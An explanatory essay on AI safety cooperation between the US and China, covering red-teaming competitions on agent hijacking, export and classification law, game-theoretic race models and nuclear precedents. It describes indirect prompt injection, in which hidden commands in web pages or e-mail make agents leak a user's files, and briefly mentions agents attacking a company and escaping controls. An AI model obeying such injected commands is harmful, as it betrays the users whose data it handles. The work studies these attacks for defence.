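# AI Safety Cooperation Between Rival Powers and the Role of Academic Exchange

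## What a safety finding is and how it can cross a border

AI safety cooperation between rival powers means that states competing for military or economic advantage share knowledge about how AI systems go wrong and how to prevent it. The United States and China are the most important pair. Officials and scientists in both countries worry that advanced AI could cause serious accidents or help people do serious harm. Yet Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues found in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) that the two governments cooperate far less on AI than their universities and companies do. Researchers from both countries write papers together, attend the same conferences and meet in organised dialogues. Whether this contact can make up for the lack of communication between governments, especially about secret military work, depends first on what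 safety findings there are to share and how they could reach the other country.

Suppose an American laboratory sells AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user by reading e-mail, browsing the web or writing code. Its engineers discover that an agent will sometimes carry out a command that an outsider has hidden in a web page or e-mail it reads while working. Security researchers call this agent hijacking, or indirect prompt injection. The engineers have good reason to think that Chinese agents have the same fault.

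The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests advanced AI models, summarises a public competition in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. More than 400 people tried to hijack 13 leading models, and they succeeded at least once against every one. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers models from American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. It reports that 8,648 of some 272,000 attempts worked, with success rates from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants saw more of the agent's situation than a real attacker would, so these rates are an upper bound. One family of nearly identical attacks worked on nine models and in 21 of the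 41 test scenarios, and the researchers suspect a weakness in something the developers have in common, such as the way they train models to follow instructions.

The models share this fault, though not equally. Attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5, the best defended model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against each of the others, but attacks that beat Alibaba's Qwen model never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A laboratory that studies its own well-defended agents therefore finds attacks that also work on its rival's weaker ones, while the rival learns much less from studying its own. If the laboratory shares its findings, it helps the rival repair its agents and gives up an advantage.

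### Four kinds of finding

A safety finding is knowledge about how an AI system fails or how to prevent that failure. The laboratory in the example has several such findings, which differ greatly in what sharing them would reveal.

A safety method is a technique for testing AI systems or making them safer. One example is a kit that runs an agent through scenarios containing hidden commands. Another is a design that keeps the text an agent reads separate from the part of the program that decides what it does. A rival that receives the kit learns how to test agents but almost nothing about whose agents fail. The worry with sharing methods is capability spillover, in which safety work also makes a system more powerful. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) gives the standard example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers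 train the model towards the answers those people prefer. The technique makes a model safer but also more useful, to a rival as much as to anyone else.

*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) takes a more relaxed view, treating safety research and performance research as separate, so that states can coordinate on the first and restrict the second. It points out that companies often release their testing tools for this reason. The separation mostly holds for testing tools but not for training techniques, and even tests can help improve performance. Bucknall and colleagues note that the instruction to "think step by step", which testers use to draw out a model's best performance, also made models better at many tasks. Guest and Williams suggest that rivals concentrate on methods with little spillover, such as ways to detect that a system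 is behaving abnormally.

A general failure mode is a way of failing that many systems of one type share. In the example, it is the bare statement that agents from many makers will obey commands hidden in the material they read. This is the least risky of the findings to share because it identifies no target. The rival can infer that the laboratory's own agents have the problem, but it could have guessed that from its own agents.

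A specific vulnerability, by contrast, is an exploitable flaw in one identifiable system. An example is the exact wording that makes a particular version of the laboratory's agent send a user's files to a stranger. Anyone who has that wording can use it until the engineers repair the flaw. Guest and Williams apply the point to states, arguing that if a country reveals that the AI systems in its critical infrastructure are fragile, its rivals learn what to attack.

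The organisers of the hijacking competition had to decide who should get which of these. They published the test kit but withheld most of the attack texts. The texts they released included 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen but not on any closed model, meaning one whose developer keeps its inner workings private. Each partner company received the full attack data on its own models and on the open-weight models, which anyone can download and which included models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. The British and American government institutes received everything. Dziemian and colleagues include staff of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic but nobody from a Chinese developer. So the American partners have detailed knowledge of how Chinese agents fail, while a Chinese developer has the test kit, the 95 attacks and an offer to run evaluations on the full set for anyone who asks.

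The last kind is the incident report, an account of a harmful or unauthorised event and, where known, its cause. OpenAI published one in August 2026 about its own agents' attack on another company. Suppose that a hidden command did make one of the laboratory's agents send out a client's files. The rival would learn from a useful report what the agent did and why, but also where the client uses agents, how long the staff took to notice and what they did next. Shoker and colleagues describe a workshop, hosted by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, where participants could not agree on which model behaviours count as incidents, why anyone would report them, or how to ensure accuracy while protecting trade secrets and users' privacy.

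What arms control scholars call the transparency-security trade-off is sharpest for specific vulnerabilities and incident reports. Information that reveals enough to reassure a rival may also help that rival attack.

### Who holds a finding and how it travels

Companies know most about their own systems, but they have commercial and patriotic reasons to keep quiet. Guest and Williams suggest that some may not want employees to attend international dialogues at all, for fear that they will reveal what the firm has achieved internally. University researchers depend on publishing for their careers, but they can study only the models they have access to. AI safety institutes are state-backed bodies that test advanced AI models, though some go by other names. Two of them, CAISI and its British counterpart, get access and data that universities do not, and they answer to governments. Armed forces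 know how systems fail in the field, but they are the least likely of these groups to share what they know.

Several organizations can hold the same finding at once. If an army discovers the hijacking fault in its own AI agents and classifies the discovery, a university group can still find the fault in a commercial model and publish it.

A safety finding reaches the most people through a published paper. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an earlier competition against agents based on 22 leading models. It appeared at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, where any Chinese engineer could read it. Papers are slow, however, and authors leave out what they think is dangerous. Conversation at a conference can fill some of the gaps, such as which defences the authors tried without success, but this depends on who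 happens to be there.

Track II dialogue is organised, unofficial contact between experts who do not speak for their governments. Diplomats call it Track 1.5 when some officials also attend in an unofficial capacity. *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, cites a count by Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, of 12 such dialogues between China and the West. Participants can use them to test ideas before officials have fully developed their positions, according to Brookings (2026), a Washington think tank that, with Tsinghua University, runs one of the longest-lived dialogues. The informality also carries a risk that participants will reveal a country's capabilities, which Guest and Williams think could happen on purpose, to build trust, or by accident, because participants cannot discuss a topic without touching on them.

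Safety institutes can pass findings to each other or test a model together, as the American and British ones have done. This shares more detail than any dialogue does, but it also requires more trust. Bucknall and colleagues observe that joint testing may require privileged access to the models and the testing systems, and a hostile partner could tamper with either. They judge that rivals would find it harder to work together on testing than on shared protocols or ways of verifying each other's claims. An institute can also publish its findings, including those about a rival's models. CAISI announced that DeepSeek's models were easier to hijack than leading American ones.

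The remaining route is Track I, the official channel between governments. It includes the incident channel, an agreed line for one government to warn another of a serious AI event. The United States announced such a line with China in September 2026. Only Track I can carry a finding that a state has made secret, and only if the state chooses to send it.

### Classification and export control

Classified information is information that it is a crime to release to people without state clearance. The main US rules are in the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). Authorized officials may mark information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on whether its release could do damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage to national security. They may classify only information that the government owns, controls or produced, or that others produced for it, and only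 if it falls into certain categories. One category, "vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems" that bear on national security, fits a flaw in a military AI agent well.

A company that finds the hijacking fault in its own commercial product, with its own money, would normally be outside these rules. But if it finds the fault while adapting the agent for the Pentagon, and believes the finding needs classification, it must protect the finding and send it to the agency concerned, which has 30 days to decide. The same duty applies to other contractors and to holders of government grants. If the agency classifies the finding and cannot name an earlier date for release, it stays secret for ten years, or up to 25 if officials consider it sensitive enough.

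The order bars officials from classifying information to hide an error or spare an agency embarrassment, and from classifying basic research that has no clear connection with national security. But they may classify a collection of public facts if the collection reveals something new and harmful. A list of published weaknesses, combined with a list of the agents an army uses, could qualify. Under the order, unauthorised disclosure of foreign government information is also presumed to damage national security. A warning that Beijing gave Washington in confidence might therefore never reach the American engineers who could use it.

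A state uses export controls to stop certain goods, software and technical knowledge from going abroad without a licence, including knowledge that a private firm owns and no official has classified. COGR's *Overview of ITAR Regulations* (2001), a handout from an association of American research universities, reproduces a rule that treats a spoken exchange of information as a release of technology for export, so even an informal conversation at a conference can be an export.

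Most academics never need to worry about this, because open research is exempt. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the main American controls on civilian technology. Its current rule, *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, exempts technology or software that results from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), researchers may send the work to foreign co-authors, journal editors or the organisers of an open conference before the paper appears, provided they do so with a view to publication. The exemption does not apply if an employer or sponsor restricts publication, according to a question and answer in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010).

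The principle goes back to the Cold War. In a 1985 directive, now in the Reagan Library, the US government accepted that universities and open scientific communication had played only a minor part in how the Soviet Union obtained American technology. It decided to leave fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible and to classify research where national security required control.

The exemption lets a researcher tell the whole world about a fault in AI agents without a licence. But a researcher who thinks the details are too dangerous to publish, and wants to send them privately to the one Chinese company that could repair its product, can no longer rely on it. Whether the message then needs a licence depends on what it contains and who receives it, and many people would rather avoid the question. The law restricts private warnings about specific vulnerabilities most, and general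 failure modes and published methods least. Bucknall and colleagues note that even for open work, national guidance typically requires researchers to consider a partner's possible military links, and may ask them to check the partner against sanctions lists.

### When researchers can make up for official silence

Contact between researchers can do what governments would otherwise do only if a safety finding reaches someone on the other side who can act on it. The finding must also arrive in time, be credible, and include enough detail to use, and it can be useless if any one of these conditions is missing.

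Published findings are the easiest to share with the other side, and those that began in military laboratories are the hardest. How much a delay matters depends on the kind of finding. The competition tested models from 2025, and developers were already replacing them when the paper came out in March 2026. The delay did little harm for the general failure mode, since the weakness seems to affect the whole family of systems. For a specific vulnerability, a delay of weeks can allow a theft that a repair would have prevented, and classifying the finding for ten years is effectively the same as never sharing it.

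Detail is what published findings most often lack, and the omission is deliberate. An engineer in Beijing can use the open test kit to check whether an agent is vulnerable, but must devise most of the attacks independently. That is enough to start work on a defence but not to fix a specific vulnerability.

The engineer also has to believe the finding. Shoker and colleagues warn that outsiders find it hard to verify what developers write about their own models, and that adversaries may have reasons to exaggerate or understate what their systems can do. Recipients can check some findings by repeating the test at home. If the hidden command works on a Chinese agent in a Chinese laboratory, nobody there needs to trust the American who reported it. An incident report can't be checked this way, so outsiders have to rely on the sender's word unless they can inspect the logs.

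The last condition is easy to forget. A professor who learns of the fault can write about it, but only the developer can retrain the model, and only the ministry or army that uses the agents can take them out of service. Even a direct line to the right office may not be enough. During the crisis over a Chinese balloon above the United States in February 2023, the People's Liberation Army did not take the American defence secretary's call on the military hotline.

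## Models of when a state tells a rival about a failure

A warning line is useful only if a government wants to send a warning. Political scientists and AI researchers have built formal models of rivalry that bear on this choice, although they did not design them to study failure reports. Such a model has a few players, usually two states, each with a list of possible actions and a value for every outcome. The modeller then looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice.

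### An illustration with numbers

Suppose state A discovers the hijacking fault in its own AI agents and in those of its rival, state B. Suppose also, for illustration, that B runs a 4% risk of a serious accident and that a warning would cut that to 1%. The accident would cause a loss of 1,000, of which 30% would fall on A, perhaps because the two economies share suppliers and computer networks. A's expected benefit from telling B is therefore 3% of 300, or 9.

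Telling B also brings losses for A. B might use the fault against A's own agents, an expected loss of 2. The technical explanation might help B build more capable agents, and this capability spillover is a loss of 5. Admitting the fault would lose A another 3 in prestige. The total loss is 10, one more than the benefit, so A stays silent. If A repairs its own agents first, B can no longer exploit them, so the loss falls to 8 and A tells B.

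The decision depends heavily on A's 30% share of the loss. If A would bear only 20%, the warning is worth 6 to A, and A stays silent even after the repair. At 40%, the warning is worth 12, and A sends it at once. Repairing first changes the decision only when A's share is between about 27% and 33%. A therefore has almost no reason to warn B about a possible accident inside one of B's factories, but a strong reason to warn it about a cyber tool that could spread across borders.

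But A's silence is wasteful if the other 70% of the loss falls on B, because the warning is then worth 21 to B. B could offer A a trade concession worth 2 in return, and both would be better off. Rivals have sometimes shared safety technology without payment, as the United States did when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Such cases are unusual, and several features of the models explain why.

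### Why rivals conceal weaknesses

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked a similar question about war: why would rational leaders ever fight when a settlement would be better for both sides? War is destructive and risky, so if two states dispute something they can divide, there should be some division that both prefer to fighting. Suppose the whole is worth 1, A has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. A can then expect 0.5 from a war and B 0.3, so any settlement that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both.

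Part of Fearon's answer is that states have private information about their capabilities and resolve, and an incentive to misrepresent it. Suppose a hidden flaw in A's military AI has reduced its real chance of winning to 40%. If B knew, the most it would concede to A in a settlement would fall from 0.7 to 0.5. A therefore has good reason to hide the flaw and bargain as if its systems worked. B knows that A would give the same assurances with or without a flaw, so it learns little from them.

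Warnings are hard to believe for the same reason. If A tells B that a certain type of agent is dangerous, B may suspect that A only wants to slow B down. An admission of weakness is easier to believe than a boast because it puts A at a disadvantage, unless A wants B to underestimate A.

Fearon's other explanation is a commitment problem. Two states may both prefer a bargain but fail to make it because one could not be trusted to keep it later. B can promise not to exploit what A reveals, but nobody can enforce that promise. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies both explanations to a race for AI far more capable than people and treats the commitment problem as the more serious.

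*War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. Rivals always have some private information but usually do not fight. Explaining why a particular war happened is close to explaining why a tossed coin landed on heads. The objection also applies to disclosure. Fearon's account explains why a state might conceal a failure, but it cannot be used to predict which failures a state will conceal.

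### How much openness an agreement can bear

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) builds a commitment problem into a model of inspections. One state can arm itself in secret, and the other wants to know whether it is doing so. In each round, the inspecting state either proposes how to divide what they dispute or takes costly action, such as attacking or building up its own forces. The arming state decides whether to allow monitoring, whether to accept the proposal and whether to invest in weapons. Monitoring makes secret arming easier to detect. It may also make the inspecting state stronger in a conflict, because inspectors see more than the weapons they came to check.

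The arming state will keep an agreement only if it expects to lose at least as much by cheating as it expects to gain. In slightly shortened notation, the condition is:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right side is the temptation to cheat. G is how much better off the arming state would be with new weapons than if the other state caught and punished it, λ is the chance that one round's investment succeeds, and k is what the investment costs. The left side is the expected penalty. S is the value the agreement saves by avoiding arms and conflict. A cheating state loses S if its investment succeeds, because the new weapons are then visible, or if the investment fails but inspectors detect it, which they do with probability τ. The factor δ, slightly below one, discounts the next round's gains and losses.

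Better monitoring raises τ and makes cheating less attractive, so an agreement requires some minimum level of openness. There is also a maximum, beyond which the inspecting state has learned so much that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement. Because of this transparency-security trade-off, no agreement will work if the minimum is higher than the maximum. Coe and Vaynman prove that if monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, some agreement would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

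Coe and Vaynman's main example is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Iraq still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because, they argue, it expected the United States to use what inspectors learned to help overthrow the government. The outside world never received convincing evidence that the programmes had ended, and the United States invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, Britain also resisted inspections of its forces for fear that they would expose weaknesses. The great powers did limit large warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission.

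The cases show that officials worried about the trade-off in very different settings. They are less useful for measuring how often it was decisive, because Coe and Vaynman chose a few important negotiations instead of sampling from all of them. The arms races they study account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, but that figure does not measure how much of the arming the trade-off caused.

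The trade-off is probably severe for military AI. Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worse for capabilities that are small, quick to produce and similar to civilian products, and for sites that hold other secrets, such as military bases. They point out that warships are easier to limit without inspections than cyber weapons of similar impact.

These conditions can change with a country's politics. According to a New Books Network summary, Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), argues that uncertainty caused by a change of leadership or social unrest can make arms control possible between enemies.

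### When rivals learn how close they are

A failure report can also reveal how advanced a state's AI is. For instance, an account of an agent that escaped its controls shows what the agent was able to do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that knowing how advanced a rival's AI is can increase the danger, even if nobody uses that knowledge to attack.

In one model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner then causes a disaster with probability 1 minus its safety level. A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 minus e, where e is the level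 of enmity, so at an enmity of 1 it is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for three states of knowledge. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster in a race between two teams, for two sets of values:

| Setting | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, maximum capability 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
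| Enmity 0.5, maximum capability 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In both rows of the table, risk is lowest when teams don't know where they stand, because they then gain little by cutting safety. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut safety because they are unlikely to win otherwise. A disaster is then likely only if a weak team wins, which requires the other team to be weak as well. When both capabilities are public, the leader cuts safety whenever its rival is close behind, even if both are strong.

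When enmity is high or differences in capability are large, close races are the greater problem, and public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge. Public knowledge is safer when enmity is low and the differences are small, as in the second row. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share information in that situation and keep it secret otherwise, although they admit that secrecy makes it harder to build trust.

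Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, question the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. Research involves luck, and a state that is behind sometimes makes the discovery first. They keep most of the earlier set-up for two states but add a measure of how decisive the race is, m. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, its chance of winning is:

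P(state 1 wins) = e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.72. A state with a lead of 0.1 has a 52% chance of winning when m is 1 and an 88% chance when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the leader's chance of winning approaches 100%, and the model approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

This change reverses the advice for many races. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive. In one example with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge becomes more dangerous once decisiveness (m) reaches about 6. Below that, two states that know they are close have little to gain from cutting safety, since a small lead barely improves their chances. If they cannot see each other's capability, a weak state still gambles because it assumes it is behind.

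Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of private information with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the American total had passed 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that a credible account of the real Soviet numbers might have prevented the race. The case is an imperfect test of the model because it mainly shows a larger build-up, while the risk in the model comes from neglecting safety.

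It is also hard to tell how decisive a real race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues infer it from how confident scientists and officials are that progress will be rapid. In 2023 they cited experts who thought human-level AI was decades away, which would make the race less decisive and openness safer. AI has advanced quickly since then, and officials who believe a small lead will settle the race could use the same model to argue for secrecy.

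In their model, states have another reason to neglect safety if the loser of the race also runs dangerous tests. Each state bears the full burden of its own precautions while its rival gets part of the benefit, so both take fewer precautions. A faces the same problem in the illustration, because it bears the full burden of a warning but receives only 30% of the gain.

Coe and Vaynman treat better monitoring as the way to an agreement, while Armstrong and colleagues find that information can make a race more dangerous. These positions are compatible because the models give states different options. Coe and Vaynman's states can make a deal and punish cheating, so information helps them enforce the deal. States in the race models cannot make deals and can respond to news about a rival only by adjusting their own safety. The race models also leave out the decision to disclose. The modellers fix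 what each state knows and compare the results, so they can show whether disclosure would be dangerous but not whether a state would choose it.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models agreements in a technology race. The laggard gives up one dangerous kind of technology, and in return the leader shares other discoveries. Both sides can find such a pact worth keeping without an outside enforcer. When the rewards of leading are high, whether the pact works depends on how far behind the laggard is.

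### When safety knowledge leads to more risk

Unlike knowledge of a rival's strength, a safety method lowers the chance that a given system will cause an accident. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) shows why sharing such a method may still not be beneficial.

In this model, two states gain knowledge of a technology over time, and each can see how much the other knows. In every round, a state can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or use a weaker version it understands better. A more powerful version is more likely to win the contest but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can use the technology without risk, which gives states a reason to wait.

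If the most powerful version becomes safer, each use does less harm on average, but states also become more willing to use it, an effect called risk compensation. Stafford and colleagues give an example with an enmity of 0.3 in which one state is ahead. When the powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster each time it is used, both states can hold back, and if the laggard catches up they use only the weaker version. When the risk is below about 17%, both use the powerful version at every stage. A safety improvement that cuts the risk from 21% to 16% therefore removes their reason for caution and raises the chance that the race ends in disaster.

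The effect of sharing safety work depends on how hostile the rivals are. Bitter enemies are already willing to use the riskiest version of a technology, so making it safer usually reduces the overall danger. Moderately hostile rivals may have been holding back, and a small improvement can tempt them to use it. Stafford and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share safety work until it makes a large difference. They mention fully autonomous weapons, which major militaries had avoided for fear of terrible mistakes, but which governments might decide to use after a modest improvement in reliability. Even so, more enmity never lowers the risk in their calculations and often raises it.

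In the illustration, B might react to the warning by giving its agents more important work. Once A has repaired its own agents, it still loses 8 by telling B, so the warning is worthwhile only if B's accident risk falls by at least 2.7 percentage points. If B's wider use of agents raises the remaining risk from 1% to just 1.4%, A stays silent. If it raises the risk above 4%, the warning has made both states less safe.

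Stafford and colleagues also disagree with the earlier race models about close races. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology until it has caught up, so the danger rises as the gap closes. But a laggard that is both capable and very hostile takes the risk while it is behind and becomes more careful once it catches up. Armstrong and colleagues find close races dangerous when both sides know their positions, because the teams in their model have a fixed capability and race only once. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, knowledge grows, and a state that catches up can get the same performance at a lower risk.

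The later model's results come from a preliminary draft and describe the safest equilibrium available, so real states could do worse. The model also omits any decision to share the improvement in safety, which reaches both states at once, and any separate capability spillover from the shared knowledge.

### Which safety research is easiest to share

The models do not specify how much a state stands to lose by sharing particular kinds of AI research. Bucknall and colleagues offer a rough guide by assessing whether cooperation in each of four areas could advance AI capabilities in general, help a rival more than oneself, expose secrets or give a hostile partner a chance to do harm.

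Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. Protocols are written procedures and shared definitions, such as what counts as an AI incident. Infrastructure covers shared software and computing facilities. Evaluations are tests of what a system can do and how safely it does it. The table summarises Bucknall and colleagues' conclusions about each area.

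| Area | Advances AI generally | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Lets a partner do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely for most uses | Avoidable if both sides already know the facts to be checked | Inspectors may see hardware and security systems | A hidden backdoor could let a state fake compliance |
| Protocols | Unlikely | Minimal | Little need to share any | No direct access to systems, though states may bend standards to suit themselves |
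| Infrastructure | Possible, though much already exists | Limited, since both sides can use it | Possible where it builds on national systems | Misuse of computing power, or backdoors |
| Evaluations | Mostly indirect | Possible when a test draws out a model's best performance | Serious for cyber tests, slight for tests of bias | Small for shared test questions, larger for joint testing |

Protocols are well suited to sharing because they mostly record what both sides already know. Sharing them therefore carries little risk, but it also transfers little new knowledge. For example, a common definition of an incident would make later reports easier to compare, but it would not reveal any incidents.

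Verification is well suited to cooperation between rivals because it usually confirms a claim without revealing anything new about the system. It could also ease the mistrust that Fearon describes. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in the open and rewarding anyone who finds a hidden flaw, so that neither side can easily rig them.

Cooperating on infrastructure is harder because a computing cluster built for safety experiments can also train dangerous systems, and a partner could tamper with shared software. The difficulty of cooperating on evaluations depends on what they test. Researchers may need to know how real power grids are vulnerable to test whether a model can attack one, but they need no such secrets to test for false or biased answers. A rival can also use an evaluation to measure its progress towards a dangerous capability.

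Bucknall and colleagues' favourable view of verification mostly concerns joint research on verification tools, so it need not conflict with Coe and Vaynman, who regard monitoring as the main obstacle to arms control. Scientists from two countries can design a way to measure computing power without entering each other's data centres. But using it on a real military facility would again raise the problem of what else the inspectors might see.

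These ratings are the researchers' own judgement, supported by examples from other technologies. The researchers did not measure how often cooperation had leaked secrets or advanced a rival's systems, or weigh the benefits of cooperation against the risks. A riskier area may therefore be a better choice than a low-risk one that achieves little. Risks can also vary more within an area than between areas. For example, cooperating on software for running tests may be safer than cooperating on inspections of data centres, even though verification, which includes such inspections, has the better rating overall.

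## What nuclear rivals hid and what they shared

States with nuclear weapons have repeatedly had to decide whether to tell a rival about a failure, a decision the race models leave out. Some hid dangerous faults even from their own engineers, and others invited the rival's scientists to measure a nuclear explosion. The best documented cases are the dramatic ones, so they can show how disclosure worked or why it failed, but not how often states chose it.

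### A reactor fault that its operators did not understand

The Soviet Union built a type of power reactor called the RBMK, in which graphite sustains the chain reaction and boiling water carries away the heat. It had two dangerous faults. In some conditions, more steam in the core sped up the reaction, which produced more heat and more steam. The other fault was in the emergency stop, which inserted neutron-absorbing rods into the core. Most of the rods had a length of graphite attached below them. When a fully raised rod began to move down, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core, and the reaction there at first grew stronger. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

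Soviet engineers had warnings about both faults. In 1975 an accident damaged a reactor at the Leningrad plant and showed, at least in hindsight, that a surge in one part of the core could wreck it. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, found that the staff at Chernobyl did not know what had happened at Leningrad or why, because the organisations that ran the plants did not exchange such information. According to Chornobyl NPP's page *Reasons and scale of the accident*, engineers documented the fault in the rods in December 1983, in tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania and at Chernobyl's Unit 4, the reactor that exploded on 26 April 1986.

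Secrecy explains only part of this. The Leningrad finding never reached the operators who needed it, but after the discovery at Ignalina, the chief engineering organisation told every RBMK plant that it intended to stop operators from raising the rods completely. It never imposed the limit, and the IAEA concludes that "apparently the matter was forgotten". On the night of the accident, the operators had raised almost all the rods. Nobody knows for certain what started the final surge, but the advisers think lowering the rods probably contributed decisively.

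In August 1986 the Soviet government sent 28 specialists to a meeting in Vienna, where they blamed the Chernobyl reactor's staff for breaking operating rules. Physics Today's *Soviets Assess Cause of Chernobyl Accident* (1986) called their report "very frank", but the report left out the fault in the control rods. The advisers in Vienna found the explanation plausible and did not look for others, partly because foreign analysts had incomplete information about the design. Their 1992 report withdrew several accusations against the operators, including the claim that they had broken a rule against running the reactor at low power, because there had been no such rule.

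The correction relied heavily on two later Soviet inquiries. The chairman of one told Nuclear Engineering International that the official who ordered it had warned that it could have serious political consequences. Soviet scientists had spent five days with many of the world's reactor experts at the Vienna meeting, but the experts, who had no RBMK of their own to test, could not tell that the Soviet account left out the most important design fault.

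An open report can also fail to help. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States, American operators and regulators made far-reaching changes. The IAEA found that the Soviet Union had not acted on the lessons, which included better operator training and systematic study of earlier incidents. The Soviet regulator lacked the independence and power to make plants do so, so a detailed account from abroad was of little use.

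### Why a simple lock is easier to share than a complex one

American engineers developed permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, at the start of the 1960s, when the United States kept many weapons on allied territory in Europe and worried about who could use them. The Kennedy administration decided that Soviet weapons should have such locks too. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a speech at a conference in Michigan, explaining the principle without revealing how any American bomb worked. It is much less clear how far Soviet engineers relied on American information when they built their own controls.

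In *Keep your enemies safer*, Ding (2024) asks why the United States helped some nuclear states in this way but not others. It seems to have good reason to help any of them, since an accidental explosion in any country could start a war. Earlier explanations focus on the helping state's motives. Helping may appear to endorse the other state's weapons, and so encourage more countries to acquire them. The recipient may also take more risks with its weapons once they are safer, as in the risk compensation model. Helping may also hurt leaders politically at home.

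Ding accepts that these concerns matter but argues that the technology matters too. One side can describe a basic lock well enough for the other to build it, but sharing a complex system also requires tacit knowledge, the practical skill that experts acquire through experience and cannot fully write down. To pass it on, the system's makers have to work with the other side's experts on particular problems. Modern safety devices are also built into the warhead, so discussing them can easily reveal secret design information.

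The experts therefore need to know how much they can say, and to trust their counterparts not to press for more. Ding argues that close technical cooperation builds this trust, so a government that wants to make its rival's weapons safer may be unable to if the two countries' scientists have not worked together. Ding supports the argument with interviews and archival evidence from four cases.

| Recipient | Technology | Technical cooperation | Outcome |
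|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–1963 | Basic | Little needed | The United States shared it |
| China, 1990–1999 | Complex | Too weak | The United States withheld it |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Complex | Too weak | The United States withheld it |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Complex | Close | The United States shared it |

Pakistan and the United States mistrusted each other. The United States helped Pakistan with physical security, such as equipment for guards, but did not provide American warhead locks. Pakistani officials feared that the locks might contain a hidden switch that would let Washington disable their weapons.

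The comparison among the three complex cases is the most useful, because the outcomes differ while the technology is broadly similar. But Russia also differed from China and Pakistan in having an arsenal as large as the American one, a collapsed economy and a government that wanted foreign help. Four cases are too few to separate the effect of technical cooperation from the effects of these differences. The only basic technology in the table dates from the early 1960s, so comparing it with the complex ones is partly a comparison between two periods.

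### How scientists measured each other's explosions

American and Soviet scientists also shared ways to check each other's claims. A 1974 treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States delayed ratifying it, largely because officials doubted they could measure Soviet tests from a distance. The strength of an explosion's seismic waves depends on the rock as well as the bomb, and the rock under the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan carries waves better than the rock under the American site in Nevada. An analyst who applied a formula based on Nevada tests would therefore overestimate the size of a Soviet explosion and might accuse Moscow of cheating.

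In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to set up seismic stations near both countries' test sites. By July, seismologists from American universities were recording in Kazakhstan. The Soviet Union had suspended nuclear testing, and when it resumed in 1987, it made the Americans switch off their instruments during each explosion. The team instead used chemical explosions to learn how seismic waves travelled through the region. The stations gave the Americans better data and showed that Moscow would accept foreign instruments near a secret site. They did not lead to the complete test ban that the organisers wanted and the Reagan administration opposed.

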